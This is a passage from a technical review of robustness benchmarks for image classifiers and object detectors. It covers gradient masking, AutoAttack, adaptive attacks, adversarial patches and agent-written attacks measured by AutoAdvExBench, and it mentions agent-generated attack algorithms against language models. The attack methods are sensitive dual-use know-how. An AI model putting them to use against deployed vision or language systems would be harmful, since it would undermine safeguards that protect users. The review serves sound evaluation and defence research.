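| ResNet-50, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarial training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

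Adversarial training helps against unseen attacks, but the standard test ranks the two defended ResNets in the wrong order. It also gives ConvNeXt-V2-large no credit, although that model scores within about three points of a defended network on the unseen attacks. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, does best on those attacks. Both ConvNeXt-V2-large and DINOv2 are large models with extensive pretraining, so their scores don't show that adversarial training is unnecessary.

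Robustness to random corruptions carries over poorly to unseen attacks. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error on ImageNet-C by 17 points, but in a comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, it raised accuracy on unseen attacks only from 1.0% to 1.8%.

These attacks are now public too, so a designer could train a defence on them, just as one can tune a defence to a standard attack program. The results measure robustness to unseen attacks only if researchers follow the rule against training on them.

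### Training on the web makes the corruptions familiar

The ban on training with the test corruptions assumes that researchers control what their model is trained on. This is no longer realistic for models trained on web images, many of which are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that a good ImageNet-C score from such a model may reflect exposure to these corruptions in training rather than an ability to handle new ones. This can happen even if the training data contains no test images.

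*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a study of models trained on computer-generated images, gives some support to this. It reports that such images currently lack the common corruptions. Under shot noise, a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs kept 70% of its clean accuracy (56.3%, down from 80.1%), while one trained on computer-generated images kept only 12% (5.1%, down from 42.9%). The second model was also much weaker on clean images, so unfamiliarity with noise may not explain the whole difference.

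Li, Klein and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
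- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

They applied these at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation images. They also merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people could take the same test. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In the laboratory, 19 students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose a class.

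| Distortion | EVA-G | ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 67.5% | 57.3% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 45.2% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
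| Checkerboard | 97.2% | 88.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Shapes | 81.0% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 24.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best model beats the best human on average, mainly because of the last three distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so current general-purpose models can probably do better than these figures.

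The large models' scores suggest that their robustness is not just familiarity with blur and noise, but some of it may still come from training that resembles the test. Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that EVA does well on covered pictures because it learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The evidence for this is mixed, since BEiT-v2, which learned the same way, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

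Lower scores on LAION-C don't prove that its distortions are less familiar than those of ImageNet-C, because LAION-C's distortions may just destroy more of the picture. At full strength, its stickers hide about 92% of the object. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two sets. Better evidence is the FID, a standard measure of the distance between image collections, computed from a network's features. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

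LAION-C also shows how much a designer can gain by knowing the test. Li, Klein and colleagues trained the ViT-H model further on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They did this only to check that the task was solvable, and they ask others not to train on these distortions. This gain is larger than the gap between most of the models in the table, so a single entrant who trained on the distortions could make a ranking meaningless.

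Newer benchmarks for vision-language models that answer questions about images add other corruptions and measures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that these models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and resampling. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 19 corruptions in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They found that mild corruption can raise accuracy, because unstable predictions sometimes shift from wrong to right. They chose questions on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so the effect may be less common elsewhere.

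### When matching the test is legitimate

A designer might reply that resemblance to the test corruptions is no flaw if the same corruptions will occur in use. This is right in principle. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr(f(c(x)) = y)\big],$$

the average accuracy over corruptions $c$ at roughly their real-world frequencies. If the designer knows those corruptions and frequencies, training on them is the sensible thing to do, and a test with the same mixture on new images measures what the user cares about. A factory camera with known motion blur is a plausible case. The result then supports a claim about that camera, but not about corruption in general.

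Simulated corruptions must also affect models the way real ones do. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, average performance on the ImageNet-C corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance on real photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, but 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Training a defence on artificial fog would therefore give little assurance that it works in real fog.

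Even the high correlations come from models trained on ordinary street scenes. They may not hold for a defence tuned to the artificial corruptions, because tuning can raise its score on those corruptions without raising its score on real ones. The safest check is to test the defence on real photographs from the place where the system will run.

Where such photographs are scarce, a designer can at least reserve some relevant corruptions for testing. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) simulates the damage that occurs in medical images and uses it for both training and testing. It reports one result with different corruptions in training and testing, and another with all of them in both. The first is better evidence of how a defence will handle unanticipated damage, while the second is relevant to a clinic that knows which corruptions its equipment produces.

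The argument from deployment doesn't hold when there is an attacker, who can look for corruptions outside the training set. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers altering the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

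## How much depends on the attack and not on the images?

In 2019, Wang and Zhang reported 66.9% robust accuracy for a new CIFAR-10 defence. Croce and Hein retested it with stronger attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) and measured 26.9%. Both tests used CIFAR-10 test images and the 8/255 perturbation limit, so the 40-point difference comes almost entirely from the attack.

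Computing accuracy on held-out images is enough to evaluate most machine learning models, but testing a defence is harder. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares it to writing a mathematical proof, which is easy to get wrong.

### How a defence can stop an attack without being robust

Most attacks use the model's gradients to find images that fool it. Some defences make the gradients useless to an attacker without making the model any harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. The attack then misses images that would still fool the model, so the measured robust accuracy rises while the true robust accuracy stays the same.

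Croce and Hein show how little this takes. A classifier gives each class a score $z_i$ and picks the class with the highest one. It also turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

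Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the highest score highest, so it doesn't change the classifier's answer to any picture. But if the correct class was originally 12 ahead of the next one, the probability of that next class falls from about six in a million to $e^{-120}$, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number. The computer rounds it to 0 and $p_y$ to 1. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

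Something like this happened in a real CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel value, and a cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Other attacks lowered it to about 40%. (Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43%, so they had evidently used a more suitable attack.)

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients, also listed in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Some defences contain a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others behave randomly, so the gradient changes from run to run. Others pass the image through a network many times in a row, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that get around each type. Seven of nine defences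 accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on masked gradients.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, combines four attacks with different weaknesses, so a defence that stops one will often fail against another.

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is an improved version of the step-by-step attack used in adversarial training. The older version has a fixed step size, and a poor choice weakens it. APGD starts with large steps and checks regularly whether the loss is still rising. If progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
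- **APGD with the DLR loss** runs the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It aims at nine likely wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, instead of the highest loss within the limit.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image.

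In its basic form, the DLR loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss doesn't change and the trick above no longer works.

AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so researchers can't weaken it by choosing poor ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for five CIFAR-10 defences, four of them labelled by first author and year. The perturbation limits are 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

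| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Wang, 2019 | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| Xiao, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
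| Pang, 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks give results within a point of each other on the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, but their results differ widely on the other models, which suggests gradient masking. FAB didn't fool the Xiao model on any image, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best on it. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four attacks across all the models in the study. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points worse on some model.

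### What happened when researchers tested defences again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper for all but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop was larger than 10 points for 13 models and larger than 30 for eight. They also tested nine randomised models, and seven of those lost more than 10 points.

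The corrections for the 28 CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8/255 or 0.031 fall into two groups. Eighteen models, mostly variants of adversarial training, lost less than 6 points, and the other ten lost between 11.5 and 40. The median correction was 4.0 points and the mean was 11.7. The large corrections changed the ranking. Of the 25 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest reported score fell from 68.7% to 36.5% and ended up in 17th place, below the original adversarial training from 2017.

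AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a separate attack for each of thirteen defences published at leading conferences. By then, nearly all designers were testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen, including one for speech recognition. The table shows four of the image defences, all tested on CIFAR-10.

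| Defence | How it works | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Sets all but the strongest signals in each layer to zero | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines the votes of many two-class networks | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the answers for random blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |

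In a k-winners-take-all network, a tiny change to the image can switch many signals on or off, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image. The Xiao model in the earlier table uses the same defence, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%. If the two models are comparable, even that figure is about 18 points too high.

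The ensemble failed for a more ordinary reason. It didn't seem to mask gradients at all, but its designers had run their attacks for only ten small steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and a newer attack finished off the remaining images. (These figures are for a smaller limit of 0.01.)

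Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but the adversarially trained network it was built on already had 42.5% on its own. The defence therefore added only 1.4 percentage points, although it had seemed to add more than 14.

Two years later, evaluations still had not improved enough. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defences that run an optimisation for every image they classify, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. All nine defences had lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than their papers had reported, by between 5 and 52 points. The accuracy of one defence fell from 65.1% to 12.6%. Another's fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, although it took 518 times as long to run as the network alone. Four of the nine made an already robust network slightly less robust.

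One of these four cases shows that a good attack can mislead when misused. The defence added a layer to an adversarially trained network. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the original network and passed the resulting images to the defended one. But AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when the attack fails, and the original network was robust enough that most of the images were unchanged. In a repeat of this test, the defended network appeared to have 60.9% robust accuracy. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues used a version of APGD that changes every image, the figure was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the original network.

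### How this compares with overfitting to the test set

These corrections are much larger than the known effects of reusing test images. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set added less than 0.2 points of ordinary accuracy in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, and 0.2 points of robust accuracy in Rice and colleagues' experiment. The median AutoAttack correction is about twenty times as large, and those for the ten worst models are at least fifty times as large.

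New images can lower robust accuracy by a similar amount, about 18 points on average in the study by Li and colleagues. But that drop came mostly from harder images and followed a fairly regular pattern across all the defences. A weak attack overstates some defences' robustness far more than others', so a bad method can rank first.

The attack matters less relative to the images in recent work on adversarial training. AutoAttack is now the standard test, so new scores for these models should need smaller corrections than those from 2018 to 2020. When two such defences face the same strong attack and their scores differ by a point, chance in the selection of test images may explain as much of the gap as anything the attack missed.

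### Where the dataset does matter

The choice of images can still determine whether a defence seems to work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and broke all of them. Some of the detectors relied on properties found in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, but not in CIFAR. A researcher who tested such a detector only on MNIST could have mistaken a property of the digit images for one of adversarial examples in general.

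The strongest attack also depends on the dataset. In Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST, where it lowered the reported accuracy of all nine models. It did so for only eight of the other 40 models. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, APGD with the DLR loss was usually the strongest. An attack that worked well on one dataset may therefore be too weak on another.

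The original version of FAB needs more computation and memory for every additional class, which makes it impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore targets only nine wrong classes per image, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but under 1% of them on ImageNet. Croce and Hein also attacked only 1,000 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points at the 27.6% robust accuracy they measured for one model.

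### Can a defence be tuned to AutoAttack?

AutoAttack has been public since 2020, so designers can select defences that happen to stop its four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues state the general problem as an informal theorem: for any attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. They ask researchers not to reuse their thirteen attacks as templates. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

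As a precaution, RobustBench excludes several kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't test reliably. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also shows each model's AutoAttack score alongside the lowest accuracy that anybody has found for that model.

A different set of attacks offers a check on how much tuning has happened. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built such sets from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes a model fail on each image. If $d(x_i)$ is the size of the smallest change found for image $x_i$, then

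$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

is the measured robust accuracy at limit $\varepsilon$. One run therefore gives a whole curve instead of a score at a single limit. To build a set, a program repeatedly adds whichever attack improves the result most for its cost. It chose the attacks using 17 defences, and the researchers then tested them on 13 others, so the attacks themselves had to work on models that played no part in choosing them.

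At the standard limits and with the largest budget, the new attacks were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 of these defences under an $\ell_2$ limit, but on only five under the usual cap on each pixel value. For every CIFAR-10 defence trained for the pixel cap, the two methods gave results within half a point of each other on the same 1,000 images. AutoAttack was less reliable for types of change that a defence was not trained on. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, one ImageNet defence trained for the pixel cap had 20.3% accuracy against AutoAttack but 15.5% against the new attacks.

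The close agreement suggests that the leading adversarially trained models' scores don't come from tuning against AutoAttack. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the new sets contain a modified APGD and rely entirely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues point out that the sets can't faithfully test defences that mask gradients, and a defence tuned to AutoAttack in a harmful way would probably mask gradients.

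They also found that rankings depend on the chosen limit. Over the range of $\ell_2$ limits they tried on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Some reordering is unavoidable, since a limit of zero ranks defences by ordinary accuracy. Still, a defence that leads at the standard limit may not lead at a slightly larger one.

### Testing the attack before trusting the score

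Researchers need a way to tell a weak attack from a robust model when both produce the same result. One common approach is to check the results for five warning signs of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the list doesn't catch every case. An evaluation may therefore be wrong even if it shows none of the five signs.

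Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly, by giving it a problem that is known to have a solution. Their binarization test works as follows for each image:

1. Create random variants of the image, some well inside the allowed limit and some exactly at its edge.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has only two classes. Train this layer to put the original image and the inner variants in one class and the edge variants in the other.
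3. Check that it sorts all of them correctly. Every edge variant is now an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the attack from the defence's evaluation on this modified network and see whether it finds an adversarial example.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The researchers also try random changes, because they can learn little about an attack from a test that random changes can also pass.

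Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the remaining two. For one of these two, the original attack had succeeded on only 4% of the test problems because a bug let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. Fixing the bug and running 75 steps instead of 20 raised the attack's success on the test to 100% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

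The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack worked properly, but the researchers had set it to move away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this, because the modified network starts with no mistakes. For the other defence, random changes solved more than three quarters of the problems, so the test was too easy. Passing is therefore only a minimum requirement. The standard version of the test also assumes an ordinary final layer, so a defence with an unusual design needs its own version.

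An attack's strength also depends on the software used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, which has compared 102 attacks on nine networks with the same computing budget. Its main measure, optimality, is how close an attack comes to the combined best result of all the attacks, with 100% as the maximum. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such differences often came from details like the choice of loss or the number of restarts. A paper should therefore name the library, version and settings as well as the attack, so that readers can judge how strong its test was.

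### Attacks written by AI agents

Designing an attack for each new defence takes expert time, and few defences get that attention from anyone except their designers. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could do this work. They had fixed tools such as AutoAttack in mind, so their argument may not apply to a language model that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

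*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such agents do. An agent receives the code of a defence, a limit on the perturbation and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the model. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its ordinary accuracy. To find defences, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 with public code. They could get only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. Those 46 papers provided 51 defences, and the researchers added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

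| Agent | Date of results | Real research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Later in 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | Later in 2025 | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* and are the newest published scores. Agents have become much more capable since then, so current agents can probably break more defences.

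In the March results, software was a bigger obstacle than the defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to process images in the required form, and obtained gradients for 22. It then succeeded with a simple one-step attack on 13 and with a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. An agent's failure is therefore very weak evidence that a defence is robust. A success is stronger evidence that a defence is weak, but it isn't conclusive, because some of the defences were simplified or had settings that were not ideal.

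But running an agent costs between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer could afford to run several before publishing. Agents may also find better general attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent, mainly by recombining known ideas, produced attack algorithms for language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones. If this also works for image models, a fixed attack set such as AutoAttack could become outdated sooner.

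### Slow progress on a well-defined problem

Robustness to small perturbations is an unusually clear problem, with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, an obvious measure of success and gradients to guide the attack. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that it is still largely unsolved after a decade of work, partly because of weak evaluations. They are mainly concerned with language models, where they think problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

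The figures for CIFAR-10 support a milder version of this claim. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues has 44% accuracy, and the strongest defence that Li and colleagues listed in 2023 had about 71%. That is real progress, but much of the gain came from additional training images, and ordinary models had passed 98% on unaltered images years earlier. Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that small perturbations were only ever a simplified stand-in for real attacks, useful because the problem was hard enough to drive research. If that view is right, slow progress on them is less of a failure.

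Weak evaluations slow research down because other people build on the results. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They suggest that one of these was less robust because its designers generated the training images with the same weak attack they used to evaluate it, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

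## Is COCO a sound test for defences of object detectors?

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for classifiers, and it is not easy to adapt to object detectors. A classifier assigns one label to each image, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class or misplace the box, and an attacker may want only one of these errors.

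### Mean average precision

A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps closely enough with a labelled object. The measure of overlap between a predicted box $A$ and a labelled box $B$ is intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)},$$

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

To score one class, a program sorts all the boxes for that class, from every test image, by confidence. It works down the list, and at each correct box it notes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision (AP) is the sum of these values divided by the number of labelled objects, so a missed object adds nothing. (COCO's official version smooths the values slightly.)

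Suppose the test images contain three dogs, and a detector returns four "dog" boxes that are, in order of confidence, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + 0\right) \approx 0.56.$$

COCO repeats this for ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If the second correct box has an IoU of only 0.7, it counts at five of the thresholds and fails at the other five, where the AP drops to 0.33. The average for dogs is then 0.44. Averaging over all 80 classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP. Many papers on defences use AP50 instead, which applies only the 0.5 threshold and so counts loosely drawn boxes as correct.

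An attacker can lower this score without hiding any dogs. Adding one false "dog" box at the top of the list would reduce the AP at the 0.5 threshold from 0.56 to 0.33.

Researchers compute robust accuracy by scoring each image separately. They can't do this for mean average precision (mAP), because how much a false box in one image lowers the score depends on the confidence of the boxes in all the others. An attack still gives an upper bound on the worst-case mAP, but researchers can't tighten that bound by counting an image as lost whenever any of several attacks succeeds on it.

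They also have to decide whether to attack the part of the detector's loss for the classes, the part for the positions of the boxes, or both. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, measured an AP50 of 25.5% for one defended detector when they attacked the classes, 40.5% when they attacked the positions and 29.3% when they attacked both. They didn't use AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and parts of it work only for classification.

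### Why researchers test printed patches

An attacker needs access to the digital image to make small changes to every pixel. Somebody trying to fool a security camera or a driverless car usually doesn't have that access, but can print a pattern and wear it or leave it in the road. Much of the work on detectors therefore uses adversarial patches, which change only a limited area of the picture but can change it by any amount. A hiding attack makes the detector miss the object that carries the patch, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there.

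A printed patch has to work from many distances and angles. The attacker therefore optimises one pattern $p$ over many images $x$ and random placements $t$,

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L\big(f(t(x,p)),\,y'\big)\big],$$

where $f$ is the detector and $y'$ is the answer that the attacker wants.

### Is there a RobustBench for detectors?

Detector defences have no single standard test. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists best results of 92.2% for one patch defence on INRIA-Person (a set of pedestrian photos), 66.1% for another on PASCAL VOC (an older detection dataset), and 47% for a third on pictures of traffic lights. Readers can't rank the three defences from these figures because each comes from a different dataset. *PADetBench* (2024) concluded that the field still lacked a comprehensive and rigorous benchmark for physical attacks on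 detectors.

The closest equivalent to RobustBench for detectors is DetecBench, from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 detectors. On COCO, detectors with a higher mAP on clean images tended to do better on corrupted images, but not under attack. However, DetecBench mainly compares ordinary detectors rather than defences. Its attacks are also generic, run for at most 20 steps, and were not designed for detection. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* argues that these attacks are enough because its aim is to compare relative scores, but among classifiers, weak attacks distorted the rankings as well as the scores.

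Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the first shared benchmark for patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Earlier papers had used different attacks, settings and patch positions. Zheng and colleagues made 94 patches with 13 attacks on 11 detectors and pasted them onto COCO and INRIA-Person test images. The table shows the AP50 for detecting people under hiding attacks with six of the defences. Without a defence, the average AP50 was 30.7%.

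| Defence | How it works | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Uses a generative model to find unusual regions | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Segments the picture and removes suspicious parts | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Trains a detector to find patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Smooths areas with sharp pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | Trains a segmentation network to find patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
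| Zmask | Suppresses unusually strong signals in the network | 56.7% | 6.4% |

The average scores of the first three are within a point of each other, but their worst-case scores differ by up to 15 points. The worst case matters more when an attacker can choose the patch. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that must respond in real time.

Adaptive attacks got past several of the defences but hardly affected PAD. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model, which makes it hard to compute useful gradients. This explanation is a reason to doubt the result, since many classifier defences looked strong for the same reason until somebody designed a better attack.

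Patch defences can also overfit to the patches they train on. Against a type of patch called AdvCloak, a detector defended by SAC had an AP50 of only 4.2%. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's more varied patches raised this to 71.3%, even though those patches did not include AdvCloak. The choice of training patches made far more difference here than the choice of defence did in the table.

The newest evaluations also include vision-language models, which complicates scoring because these models often return a single box, while detectors return many. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore measures only whether a person carrying a patch escapes detection. COCO supplies 155 of its 331 validation images, and a separate test on unfamiliar images uses 999 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset.

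### A controlled comparison of robust detectors

Li, Chen and Hu began by retesting older defences against small pixel changes. One of them, RobustDet, had a reported AP50 of 41.5% under attack on PASCAL VOC. They used its released code and the same 8/255 limit, and changed only the attack's step size, cutting it to a quarter. The AP50 fell to 0.7%, lower than the undefended detector's 1.3%. RobustDet relied on a component that recognises attacked images, but this component worked only when the attack took large steps.

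They then trained three kinds of detector on COCO under matching conditions. A detector has a backbone network, which extracts features from the picture, and further parts that turn those features into boxes. Developers usually pretrain the backbone on ImageNet. Earlier defences used an ordinary backbone and applied adversarial training only afterwards, on the detection data. Li, Chen and Hu started from backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each cell of the table gives the AP50 in percent on COCO's 5,000 validation images, first without an attack and then under an attack on the classes with a limit of 4/255.

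| Training | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 / 0.1 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 backbone | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T backbone | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

Together, a robust backbone and a newer backbone design raised each detector's score under attack by about 14 points. The three detectors work quite differently, but with the best backbone their scores under attack are within a point of each other. Most of the mistakes under attack were missed objects and background detected as objects.

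A detector defence's COCO score therefore depends heavily on work done on ImageNet. If two papers use different pretrained backbones, a seven-point gap between their scores may have nothing to do with the defences.

The choice of attack can also change how detectors rank. With the ResNet-50 backbone, DN-DETR did best when the attack targeted the classes, FCOS when it targeted the positions, and Faster R-CNN when it targeted both. All three attacks were variants of one 20-step method, so a stronger attack might lower the scores further.

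### New images for COCO's classes

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 detectors on new pictures of COCO's 80 classes. They searched the web for phrases such as "cartoon + dog + car" and labelled 6,782 images in six groups. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scores 37.4% mAP on COCO. On the new images it scored 25.1% for bad weather, 23.3% for paintings, 16.3% for handmade objects, 13.9% for cartoons, 10.1% for tattoos and 9.8% for sketches. Its average across the six groups was 16.4%, less than half its COCO score.

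Whether a gain on COCO carried over to COCO-O depended more on which part of the detector changed than on the size of the gain. A newer backbone raised Faster R-CNN's score by 8.2 points on COCO and 8.5 on COCO-O, and a deeper version of its usual backbone raised it by 2.0 and 2.7. NAS-FPN, a redesign of the part that combines features, raised the score by 0.6 points on COCO but lowered it by 1.3 on COCO-O. Deformable DETR, which has a different overall design, beat Faster R-CNN by 7.1 points on COCO but by only 2.1 on COCO-O.

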